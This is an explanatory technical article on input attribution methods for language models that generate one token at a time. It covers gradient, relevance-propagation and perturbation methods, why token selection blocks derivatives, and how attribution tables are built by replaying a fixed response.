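# Input attribution for text generated one token at a time

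## How language models generate text and what input attribution measures

Input attribution methods estimate how much each part of a model's input contributed to its output. For a language model, a neural network that predicts text, they assign a number to each piece of the prompt, the text that a user supplies. People use these numbers to trace a false statement in a summary back to the source document, or to find the words that triggered a harmful reply. Researchers built most of these methods for classifiers, which take an input and return one label. A language model instead produces a whole text in many small steps, and the input to each step includes the results of the earlier ones.

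### One step of generation

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training, and the model begins by looking up the embedding of each token in the prompt. Attribution methods that use derivatives work on the embeddings because derivatives measure the effect of very small changes, which can be made to a vector but not to a token.

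The embeddings then go through the layers of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe two kinds of block in each layer. An attention block brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feedforward block transforms the vector at each position separately. At the last position the result is a vector $h$ that summarises the text so far. The model compares $h$ with a second learned vector $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

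$$z_v = h \cdot u_v.$$

These scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, and the softmax function converts the whole set into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u)}.$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others.

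The network outputs only this distribution. A separate step, token selection, picks one token from it. Aboulalaâ cautions against the common phrase "predict the next best word" because it treats the two steps as one. Greedy selection always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random, with each token's chance of being drawn equal to its probability. In the three-token example, sampling picks the most likely token about two times in three. Many systems adjust the distribution before sampling. They may divide the logits by a number called the temperature, with values below one shifting probability towards the most likely tokens, or keep only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.9 (top-p sampling).

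The system then appends the selected token to the text and runs the model again on the longer input. It repeats this process until the selected token is a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Under sampling, two runs on the same prompt can select different tokens at some step, after which the model receives a different input in each run.

### The probability of a whole response

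Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response. At step $t$ the model has the prompt and the generated prefix $y_{<t}$, meaning the tokens it has already produced. The probability of the full response is the product of the probabilities at the individual steps:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}).$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Most work on attribution uses log-probabilities for this reason.

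Generating a 300-token response takes 300 sequential steps, because each step needs the token produced by the one before it. Scoring an existing response is much faster. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that a single forward pass over a complete text returns the log-probability of every token in it. Attribution is normally done on a finished response, so it can use this faster scoring.

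### Attributing a single prediction

At each step of the loop, the input is a known sequence of tokens and the output is a distribution over the next token. The analyst picks one number to explain, the target score, which is usually the logit or log-probability of the selected token. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a vector of each input feature's contribution to the prediction, relative to a baseline input. In a language model, the features are the coordinates of the embeddings, and analysts usually combine their contributions into one score per token. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use the term base attribution for any method that scores all the preceding tokens for one next-token prediction.

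The choice of target score affects how prompt tokens are ranked. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) attributed the same tokens on the same model, once using the logit and once using the log-probability. The two rankings of the prompt tokens had a rank correlation of only 0.57, where 1 would mean identical order. The log-probability also depends on every other logit through the softmax denominator, so a prompt token can raise it by lowering the logits of competing tokens. The logit of the selected token does not reflect this effect.

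The oldest family of methods uses the gradient, the rate at which the target score $f$ changes as an embedding $x_i$ changes. Gradient times input multiplies the two:

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x).$$

In a linear model, gradient times input equals each feature's weight times its value, which is exactly what the feature adds to the output. In deep networks, which are not linear, the method can fail badly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives $x$ no credit, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 accounts for the entire output.

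Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the real input:

$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying that average by the distance travelled, which is 2, gives the correct score of 1. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the change in the target score between the baseline and the real input. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. It means the scores are in the same units as the target score, so a token with a score of 0.8 accounts for 0.8 units of the change.

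Completeness does not determine how to divide the total among the inputs, because the division depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each variable one half. From (1, 0), it gives everything to $x_2$. Each result is correct for its own baseline. For text, the common baseline replaces each embedding with a vector of zeros, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a model that generates one token at a time has never learned to treat such a vector as missing information. The scores then depend on a comparison with an input unlike anything in training.

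Software also introduces a numerical gap by replacing the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Nguyen measured this gap on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. With 200 points, the scores still missed the true change by a median of 47%. The router switches sub-networks at various places along the line, and each switch causes a jump in the output that the gradients don't capture. Holding the router's choices fixed reduced the gap to 17%.

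Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network without a baseline path. In the original version, by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the output starts with a relevance equal to its own score. Each neuron $k$ then divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

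$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs supplied 3 and −1, they get 9 and −3. The total stays at 6 from one layer to the next, and so the scores at the input add up to the target score itself, apart from any share that goes to the network's constant terms. Transformers contain operations for which this rule does not work well, among them the softmax inside attention and the multiplication of one activation by another. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived separate rules for these, at about the cost of a single backward pass.

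Attention-based scores take almost no extra computation. Each attention block already computes weights $a_{ij}$ for how much position $i$ draws on position $j$, and one can average these over the network or chain them from layer to layer (attention rollout). But the weights ignore the size of the vectors they multiply, as Ferrando and colleagues note. They are also the same whichever output token is being explained, so on their own they cannot explain why the model gave one word a higher probability than another. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) add in *Jacobian Scopes* that attention scores do not directly measure an input token's causal influence on the output.

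Perturbation methods measure an effect by producing it. Remove token $i$, run the model again and record the drop:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Removing one token at a time and measuring the drop in the prediction's probability requires access only to the model's probabilities, not its internals. It takes one extra forward pass per token, so a single prediction from a thousand-token prompt takes a thousand extra passes. Removing a token can also make the text so unnatural that this partly causes the drop. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) reduces the second problem by replacing the removed tokens with plausible words predicted by another language model, RoBERTa. LIME and SHAP, two widely used related methods, perturb many tokens at a time and work out each token's contribution from the results.

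These families often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is error, and some arises because the methods measure different things, as in the example with two baselines. Both kinds of disagreement occur even for a single prediction, before generation adds any complications.

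### From one prediction to a whole response

Suppose a classifier has to name the language of the sentence "The dog is black." It returns one label, English, and any of the methods above gives one set of scores for it. Now take an example from Nguyen, in which the prompt asks a language model to translate the same sentence into French and the model answers "Le chien est noir." If each French word is one token, and leaving out the full stop, the answer takes four predictions:

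| Step | Input to the model | Selected token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prompt | Le |
| 2 | prompt, Le | chien |
| 3 | prompt, Le chien | est |
| 4 | prompt, Le chien est | noir |

Each of the four target scores has its own set of contributions. The word "chien" is an output to be explained at step 2 and an input that helps explain the outputs at steps 3 and 4. At step 4, the prefix "Le chien est" makes a masculine adjective likely, while "black" in the prompt supplies the colour. A base attribution for "noir" should therefore credit both the prefix and the prompt.

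The prefix can receive a large share of the attribution. Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on OLMoE for 120 short factual questions, with answers of at most 16 tokens, and summed the absolute scores. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total, the user's question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% fell on formatting tokens, much of it on the marker that opens the sequence and carries no content. These figures cover one model and very short answers, but they show that the scores for one generated token are a poor guide to how the prompt affected the output.

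The right map depends on the question. If the question is which of all the available tokens helped to predict "noir", the prefix belongs in the answer. If it is which prompt tokens mattered for "noir" given that "Le chien est" was already there, the answer is mainly "black". A third question is which prompt tokens account for the whole French sentence. Most people mean this one when they ask why a model answered as it did, and it is the hardest to answer. "Dog" plainly matters for "chien", but it also matters for "noir", because the adjective takes its gender from the noun the model has already selected. If the model had written "chienne", a female dog, the sentence would have had to end in "noire". Part of the influence of "dog" therefore passes through a token selection, which has no useful derivative for a gradient method to follow.

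Walker and Ewetz formally define the task as taking a model, a prompt of $P$ tokens and some portion of the response, and returning $P$ numbers, one for each prompt token. A base attribution instead returns a separate list of scores for every generated token, and the lists get longer as the response grows. For a prompt of 500 tokens and a response of 300, that means 300 lists, the first with 500 scores and the last with 799. The problem is how to reduce these lists to a single score for each of the 500 prompt tokens, when every generated token after the first depended on the ones before it.

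## Why token selection has no useful derivative

Gradient methods trace influence backwards through a computation, one operation at a time. This works when a small change in an operation's input produces a small change in its output, as it does for the matrix multiplications and softmax functions inside a transformer. In token selection, however, a small change in the logits nearly always leaves the selected token unchanged and occasionally replaces it with another.

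### Two routes from the prompt to a later logit

In the translation example, "dog" affects "noir" partly through the gender of "chien", which the model selected at step 2. It may also affect "noir" directly, since the model still receives the whole prompt at step 4.

The chain rule separates these two routes. Let $f_t$ be the logit to explain at step $t$, $x_i$ the embedding of prompt token $i$, and $e_s$ the embedding of the token selected at step $s$. The logit depends on the prompt and on $e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}$, and each of those embeddings depends on the prompt in turn:

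$$\frac{d f_t}{d x_i} = \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{s<t} \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial e_s} \, \frac{d e_s}{d x_i}.$$

The notation follows *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019), where $\partial$ marks a direct derivative, holding all other inputs constant, and $d$ marks a total derivative, counting every path. The first term is the direct effect of changing the prompt token's embedding ("dog") slightly while the generated prefix "Le chien est" stays the same. The sum is the indirect effect, with one term for each token the model has already selected.

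The direct effect includes prompt influence that passes through the positions of "Le", "chien" and "est". The transformer computes vectors at these positions, and its attention blocks bring information from the prompt into them. This influence is smooth, so it belongs to the first term. The sum contains only the influence that depends on which tokens the model selected.

Each term in the sum has two factors. The first, $\partial f_t / \partial e_s$, is the rate at which the later logit changes with the embedding of an earlier selected token. It is an ordinary derivative, usually nonzero, that standard software can compute. The problem is the second factor, $d e_s / d x_i$, the rate at which the selected token's embedding changes with the prompt.

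### Why the indirect terms are zero

Under greedy selection, the system passes on the embedding of whichever token has the highest logit. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment*, write this as a sum over the vocabulary:

$$e_s = \sum_{v} e(v) \, \mathbf{1}\big[z_v > z_u \text{ for all } u \neq v\big].$$

Here $e(v)$ is the embedding of token $v$, and the bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Unless two tokens tie for first place, exactly one bracket equals 1.

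In the earlier example, the three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. The first token leads by 1, so it keeps the highest logit under any change that moves each logit by less than 0.5. Within that range $e_s$ is constant, so its derivative is zero. The same is true for any lead, however narrow, because the logits are continuous functions of the prompt embeddings and a small enough change in the embeddings preserves the lead.

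The same reasoning applies to each generated token in turn. The first depends only on the prompt, so a small enough change to the prompt leaves it the same. The second depends on the prompt and the first token, which has not changed, so it stays the same too, and so on up to step $t-1$. Every factor $d e_s / d x_i$ is therefore zero, so the sum is zero and the total derivative equals the direct effect.

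The derivative is zero except where two tokens tie for the highest logit. There, an arbitrarily small change can decide which token is selected, so $e_s$ jumps from one embedding to another and the derivative does not exist. Such inputs normally form thin boundaries between regions where different tokens are selected. A point picked at random has essentially no chance of lying on a boundary, so mathematicians say the derivative is zero "almost everywhere".

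*Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Vlastelica, Paulus et al., 2019) describes the same situation in route planning. A solver takes road lengths and returns the shortest tour of a set of cities. Small changes in the lengths usually leave the best tour unchanged but occasionally alter it drastically. The paper points out that the derivative exists at almost every input, but the difficulty is that it equals zero. This problem is easy to overlook in attribution because the software still returns a score for every prompt token. The scores are correct derivatives, but they omit the indirect effect.

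Goyal and colleagues encountered this problem while training translation models. In their example, a model that should write "The cat purrs" writes "The dog barks". The third word is wrong because the second one is, but no gradient passes back through the selection of "dog". Training therefore pushes the model towards "purrs" after "dog", and the error in the third word does nothing to correct "dog". They studied derivatives with respect to the model's weights, but the obstacle is the same for derivatives with respect to the prompt. They replaced the selected embedding with a weighted blend of all the embeddings. This has a non-zero derivative, but it is no longer the computation that produced the text.

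### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is a single number $x$. The model selects token A if $x$ exceeds 0.5 and token B otherwise. The next logit is $2x + 3$ after A and $2x$ after B. The $2x$ is the direct effect of the prompt, and the 3 is the effect of selecting A instead of B.

| $x$ | Selected token | Next logit | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | B | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.6 | A | 4.2 | 2 |

At $x = 0.6$ the slope is 2, so moving to 0.4 should lower the logit by 0.4. It falls by 3.4 instead, and the extra 3 comes from the switch of token. The error stays at 3 however small the move is, as long as it crosses the boundary. For example, moving from 0.501 to 0.499 should lower the logit by 0.004 but lowers it by 3.004.

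Integrated Gradients, which corrected the flat-function example by averaging the gradient along a line, fails here. Between a baseline of 0 and the real input of 0.6, the gradient is 2 everywhere except at 0.5, where it does not exist. Multiplying the average gradient of 2 by the distance of 0.6 gives a score of 1.2, but the logit rises from 0 to 4.2. Integrated Gradients misses 3 of the 4.2 units, or 71%, because the logit jumps by 3 at a single point and the gradients on either side do not reflect the jump. Adding more points to the numerical sum only brings the score closer to 1.2. The method worked on the earlier function because that function rose gradually from 0 to 1, so the gradients along the line reflected the whole rise.

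This is consistent with the completeness theorem, which Sundararajan and colleagues prove for functions that are continuous everywhere and have well-behaved derivatives at all but a negligible set of points. These conditions allow kinks but not jumps. The networks they had in mind meet the conditions, but a network followed by token selection, with the selected token fed back into the network, does not.

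In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) work out when a jump, such as the missing 3 units, can be added to the score by hand. They wanted to explain lending decisions by models that include decision trees, which also have jumps. With one input variable, they replace the jump with a steeper and steeper ramp, and in the limit the variable receives the full size of the jump. With several variables, the way the jump is divided among them depends on the ramp chosen.

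An example with two variables shows that the credit each input receives depends on the path from the baseline to the input. Suppose the model selects A when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 0.5, and the input moves from a baseline of (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.2). Changing $x_1$ first gives $x_2$ all 3 units of the change in output, because the sum crosses 0.5 only when $x_2$ changes. Changing $x_2$ first gives all 3 to $x_1$. Following a straight line, with the jump replaced by a ramp that depends only on the sum, gives 2 units to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Merrill and colleagues prove that only one way of dividing the change satisfies their axioms when every boundary is at right angles to an input axis, as in a decision tree that tests one variable at a time. Their proof does not apply to the boundary between two tokens, which is a curved surface running across thousands of embedding coordinates.

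### A measured case inside a network

The completeness gap that Nguyen measured on OLMoE-1B-7B involves the same kind of jump, which occurs when the router switches between sub-networks called experts. For each token, the router scores the available experts, keeps the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs using continuous weights. This selection is a discrete step, like keeping the top token.

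The experiment covered 60 questions and compared two procedures. In one, the router selected experts afresh at every point on the line. In the other, every point used the experts that the router had selected for the real input, and only the continuous weights varied. The outcome measure, the completeness residual, is the gap as a share of the true change, pooled over the generated tokens:

$$\frac{\sum_t \big| \sum_i s_i^{(t)} - \big(f_t(x) - f_t(x')\big) \big|}{\sum_t \big| f_t(x) - f_t(x') \big|}.$$

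A complete attribution has a residual of zero. The scalar example has a residual of 71%. The residual can exceed 100% when the numerical sum overshoots because it uses too few points.

When the router selected experts afresh, the median residual was 56% with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Ordinary numerical error should shrink as the number of points grows, but this residual rose before it fell. With fixed experts, it fell from 37% at 50 points to 17% at 200. Fixing the experts gave a lower residual on all 60 questions at 50 points and on 57 of them at 200. A programming error is an unlikely explanation, because Nguyen also ran the code on a linear model and it reproduced the exact answer to within 0.001%. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral-8x7B, also gave large, erratic residuals that changed substantially once the experts were fixed.

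There is good evidence that the selection of experts caused most of the gap, though not the remaining 17%. The generated text stayed the same throughout the experiment, so these percentages do not estimate how much influence passes through selected tokens. Changing an expert alters part of the computation in one layer, whereas changing a token gives every later step a different input. The scores can still be useful as a ranking when the residual is large. On the same model, deleting tokens in the order of their scores beat random deletion orders for 91% of the tokens Nguyen explained.

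### Sampling is also an argmax

Many systems sample their tokens, and randomness might seem to smooth out the jumps. It does so only on average over many responses. For a single response, sampling amounts to taking the highest of a set of noisy scores. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, set out the method, known as the Gumbel-max trick. The system draws a random number $u_v$ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, turns it into noise $g_v$ and adds the noise to the logit:

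$$y = \arg\max_v \, (z_v + g_v), \qquad g_v = -\log(-\log u_v).$$

Each token is then selected with exactly its softmax probability. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The noise values are about −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, and the totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37. The second token has the largest total, so it is selected, although its probability is only 0.24.

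The system can apply the formula at every step, with new noise each time. The noise for all the steps then determines the entire sequence of tokens (Kim, Doucet and colleagues, 2026, *Gumbel Straight Flow*), so for fixed noise the response is a deterministic function of the prompt, as it is under greedy selection. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used this to ask how a text would have continued if one of its tokens had been different. In their example, a model says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. With "purple" in place of "blue" and the same noise, it adds that purple is the colour of lavender. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) likewise records the noise behind a piece of student writing and replays it after changing the target score in the prompt.

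Both of those methods change a whole token or instruction and run the model again. A derivative measures the effect of arbitrarily small changes, so the argument about greedy selection still applies, with $z_v + g_v$ in place of $z_v$. In the numerical example, the second token leads by 0.69, so it is still selected if each logit changes by less than 0.34. The indirect terms are again zero except at ties.

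*Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer et al., 2022) uses a biased coin to show what these zeros leave out. The coin returns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A simulation of it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if the number is at least $1 - p$. If $p$ rises from 0.60 to 0.61 and the random number stays the same, the result jumps from 0 to 1 in 1% of draws and is otherwise unchanged. The average result rises by 0.01, so the derivative of the average is 1. But the derivative for a single draw is 0 with probability one, so the average of those derivatives is also 0, because they don't account for the rare jumps that produce the whole effect.

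Rewriting the sampler does not remove the problem. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) considers all formulas that multiply the slope of the later computation at the sampled value by some weight. It proves that, for common discrete distributions, no choice of weight makes such a formula exact for all differentiable functions. In the coin example, if a later computation $f$ receives the result, the derivative of its average with respect to $p$ is $f(1) - f(0)$, but the formula uses only the slopes of $f$ at 0 and 1. The function $f(z) = 3z^2 - 2z^3$ has a slope of zero at both points but rises from 0 to 1 between them, so every weight gives 0 when the right answer is 1.

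### Cut-offs, beam search and stopping

Top-p and top-k sampling add more jumps. Both restrict the choice to a set of allowed tokens, which for top-k is the $k$ most likely. Chatzi and colleagues implement both by taking the argmax over only the allowed tokens, so the output can also jump when a token enters or leaves the set.

Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel, keeps the $k$ with the highest scores at each step and returns the best one at the end. *A Continuous Relaxation of Beam Search for End-to-end Training* (Goyal, Neubig and colleagues, 2017) traces beam search's discontinuity to the top-$k$ step, because gradients cannot pass through the choice of which partial texts to keep. When scores are nearly tied, a small change can replace the whole response, including its first words.

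Token selection also determines when the response ends. If a change in the prompt leads the model to select the end marker at step 3, the new response has no step 4 logit to compare with the original one, so the change in that logit is undefined.

### The text jumps, but its probability is smooth

The generated text changes in jumps, but in an ordinary transformer the probability of any fixed text changes smoothly with the prompt embeddings. When the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are fixed, their embeddings are constants, and the log-probability of the response is a sum of differentiable softmax terms. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as its target score.

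To see the difference in the scalar example, let the model assign token A the probability

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-10(x - 0.5))}.$$

Greedy selection still switches from B to A at $x = 0.5$, but the probability of A rises continuously, from 0.4975 at $x = 0.499$ to 0.5025 at $x = 0.501$. When $x$ moves from 0.6 to 0.4, this probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, and its logarithm falls from −0.31 to −1.31.

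An average over all the texts the model might sample is smooth as well. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give its derivative in general form. For a single sampled token it is

$$\frac{d}{dx} \mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + f \, \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x}\right],$$

where $p$ is the probability of the token drawn. The first part is the direct effect, and the second comes from the changing probabilities of the tokens. In the example, the average next logit is $2x + 3p(x)$. At $x = 0.6$ its slope is 7.9, of which 2 is direct and 5.9 comes through the selection of A or B. So the indirect effect does have a useful derivative when the question is about the model's average behaviour. That derivative describes the distribution of possible responses and not the one response that a user received.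 Estimates from a few samples can also be very noisy, as He and Wu note.

Token probabilities from the model's full softmax change smoothly, but they can jump once a cut-off is applied. With probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and a top-p threshold of 0.9, the first two tokens form the allowed set, and rescaling gives the first a probability of 0.74. If a small change takes the pair's total just below 0.9, the third token joins the set and the first token's probability drops at once to about 0.66. A token outside the set has a probability of zero, so its log-probability is not finite. Computing the log-probability from the full softmax avoids both problems.

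Gradient methods can therefore explain the probability of a fixed response, even though they cannot differentiate through the token selections that produced it. Explaining the probability is different from explaining the selections when a change in the prompt would have changed the text. At $x = 0.4$, greedy selection gives B, but the log-probability of A still has a value and a slope. An attribution for that log-probability measures how the prompt affects the probability of A, but does not show what the model would have written after B.

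## Attributing each generated token separately

Gradients cannot pass through the selection of a token, so the usual workaround is to keep the finished response fixed and explain each token separately, as if it were the output of its own classifier.

### The replay procedure

1. Run the model on the prompt and store the response as a list of token numbers.
2. Join the $P$ prompt tokens and the $T$ response tokens into one sequence, and run the model over it without selecting anything new.
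3. For each response token $y_t$, read its target score $f_t$ from the model's output at position $P + t - 1$.
4. Apply a base attribution to $f_t$, which gives a score to each of the $P + t - 1$ tokens before $y_t$.
5. Store those scores as row $t$ of a table.

Step 1 stores token numbers because splitting the decoded text into tokens again can give a different sequence. Step 2 works because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so adding later tokens does not change its output. Step 3 uses the position just before the token being scored because the output at each position is a prediction of the next token. The score of the first response token is therefore at the last position of the prompt.

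The attribution table for the translation example might look like this. The numbers are invented, and all prompt tokens other than "dog" and "black" have a score of zero.

| Token explained | dog | black | Le | chien | est |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.2 | 0.0 | | | |
| chien | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | | |
| est | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | |
| noir | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A cell is blank when its column's token does not come before the token being explained. With a 500-token prompt and a 300-token response, the table has 150,000 scores in the prompt columns and 44,850 in the generated-token columns, for a total of 194,850.

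In *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019) made a separate map for each of the first 50 words of a summary by running layer-wise relevance propagation from that word back to the article. They trained the summariser, which had 21 million parameters, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. It was a recurrent network, which processes one word at a time and carries information forward in an internal state, with an attention mechanism over the article.

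The 50 maps were nearly identical. In one example, the map for "the", the second word of the summary, highlighted mostly the same article words as the map for "investigation", the 25th. Neither highlighted "video", although the summary was largely about a video. Blocking the relevance that passed through the attention mechanism hardly changed the maps. Tuckey and colleagues suggest that most of the information went directly from the part of the network that processed the article to the part that generated the summary, and that attention made only marginal adjustments for each word. The model's summaries were poor and often repetitive, so this result is weak evidence of how similar the rows would be for a modern transformer.

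### How each method fills a row

For gradient times input, the analyst fills each row by running one backward pass from $f_t$ and multiplying each embedding by its gradient. Tokens after position $P + t - 1$ get a gradient of zero because they had no influence on $f_t$.

Integrated Gradients repeats this at each point on the line between the baseline and the real embeddings. The target remains the stored token $y_t$, even at points where the model assigns another token a higher probability. The analyst also has to decide whether to interpolate the generated prefix along with the prompt. Nguyen kept the prefix fixed by using a baseline equal to the real embeddings at the generated positions, which gives those tokens a score of exactly zero.

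Relevance propagation also needs one backward pass per row. LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, replaces the ordinary derivatives with relevance rules, so the standard backward command computes relevance. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* demonstrates this on a passage about Mount Everest that ends "the 1922 expedition reached 8,". The code takes the highest logit at the last position, starts the backward pass there with a relevance equal to that logit, and sums the result over the coordinates of each embedding. To fill a whole table, one runs a separate pass for each generated token $y_t$, starting from its logit at position $P + t - 1$. If the response was sampled, the code must use the logit of the stored token, because the highest logit may belong to a different token.

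Perturbation fills the table one column at a time. Removing "dog" and running the model once over the rest of the sequence gives new log-probabilities for all four French words, and their drops from the original values form the "dog" column. A table for 500 prompt tokens and 300 response tokens therefore takes 799 extra forward passes, one for every token except the last. Computing each row separately would take 194,850.

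ReAGent, the perturbation method by Zhao and Shan, does work one row at a time. It starts with random scores and repeats the following round:

- Choose 30% of the preceding tokens at random and replace them with words predicted by RoBERTa.
- Measure the drop $\Delta p$ in the probability of $y_t$.
- Raise the scores of the replaced tokens by $\log \frac{1 + \Delta p}{1 - \Delta p}$ and lower the others by the same amount.

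If the probability drops by 0.4, the scores of the replaced tokens rise by 0.85 and the scores of the rest fall by 0.85. Over many rounds, tokens whose replacement tends to hurt the prediction get the highest scores. The loop stops when $y_t$ remains among the model's three most likely tokens after the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens are replaced with RoBERTa's words. A softmax then turns the scores into a distribution that sums to 1. Zhao and Shan average three such runs for each generated token.

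Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compute the following score for each preceding token $i$ in a layer:

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_c \frac{\partial z_{y_t}}{\partial o_c} \, \lambda_i \, v_{ic}\right).$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector that the attention block uses from token $i$, $\lambda_i$ is a weight based on how well token $i$ matches the current position, and $o$ is the block's output at the position that predicts $y_t$. The derivative measures how much each coordinate $c$ of $o$ matters for the logit. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the method records support for $y_t$ but not evidence against it. Huang and Chan then combine the layers and normalise the result.

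### Captum and Inseq

Captum and Inseq are software toolkits that automate this procedure. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* documents one class for perturbation methods and another for gradient methods. The user supplies a prompt and, optionally, a response. If the user doesn't supply a response, Captum generates one by greedy selection, up to 25 tokens long. The result can contain one set of scores for each response token and another for the response as a whole.

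For perturbation methods, the user can choose either the log-probability (the default) or the probability. The gradient class always uses the log-probability. Two of the perturbation methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, return scores only for the whole response.

By default, Captum's perturbation class replays the response token by token, as in the original generation. It can also process the joined sequence in a single pass, as in step 2 above. This is faster, but according to the Captum documentation, the logits may differ slightly because of mechanisms such as caching, which reuses stored results from earlier positions. The two modes are mathematically equivalent, so the differences come from the numerical details of the computation.

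Inseq, a toolkit by Sarti and colleagues for models that generate sequences, serves as shared infrastructure for attribution research. Zhao and Shan used it to run LIME and the gradient methods they compared with ReAGent. Huang and Chan used it for their own comparison, mostly with its default settings.

According to Nguyen, both toolkits typically explain one next-token prediction at a time and include the generated prefix among the tokens that can be scored. Captum's documentation does not fully match this description, because it defines the input as the prompt for which the software computes attributions. A user who wants columns for the generated tokens should therefore check that the output contains them.

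### Choosing the target score

The logit, log-probability and probability of a token all describe the same prediction, but their gradients differ:

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_y = p_y \, \nabla \log p_y.$$

The gradient of a token's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by token probability. A prompt token that raises every logit equally therefore gets credit if we attribute the logit, but not if we attribute the log-probability.

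Nguyen compared the rankings of the prompt tokens under all three scores, using Integrated Gradients on the same 120 factual questions as before.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The log-probability and the probability agree least, which is surprising because each rises whenever the other does. With plain gradients at the real input, their rankings would be identical, since the probability's gradient is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by $p_y$, which is the same positive number for every prompt token. Integrated Gradients, however, averages gradients over many points on a line, and $p_y$ changes along it, so the two scores weight the points differently. If $p_y$ is 0.01 at one point and 0.9 at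 another, the log-probability gives the two points equal weight, whereas the probability gives the second point 90 times the weight of the first.

The large numerical error of Integrated Gradients on OLMoE may explain some of the disagreement. But the three scores would differ even without numerical error because their formulas differ, so two tables are comparable only if they use the same score.

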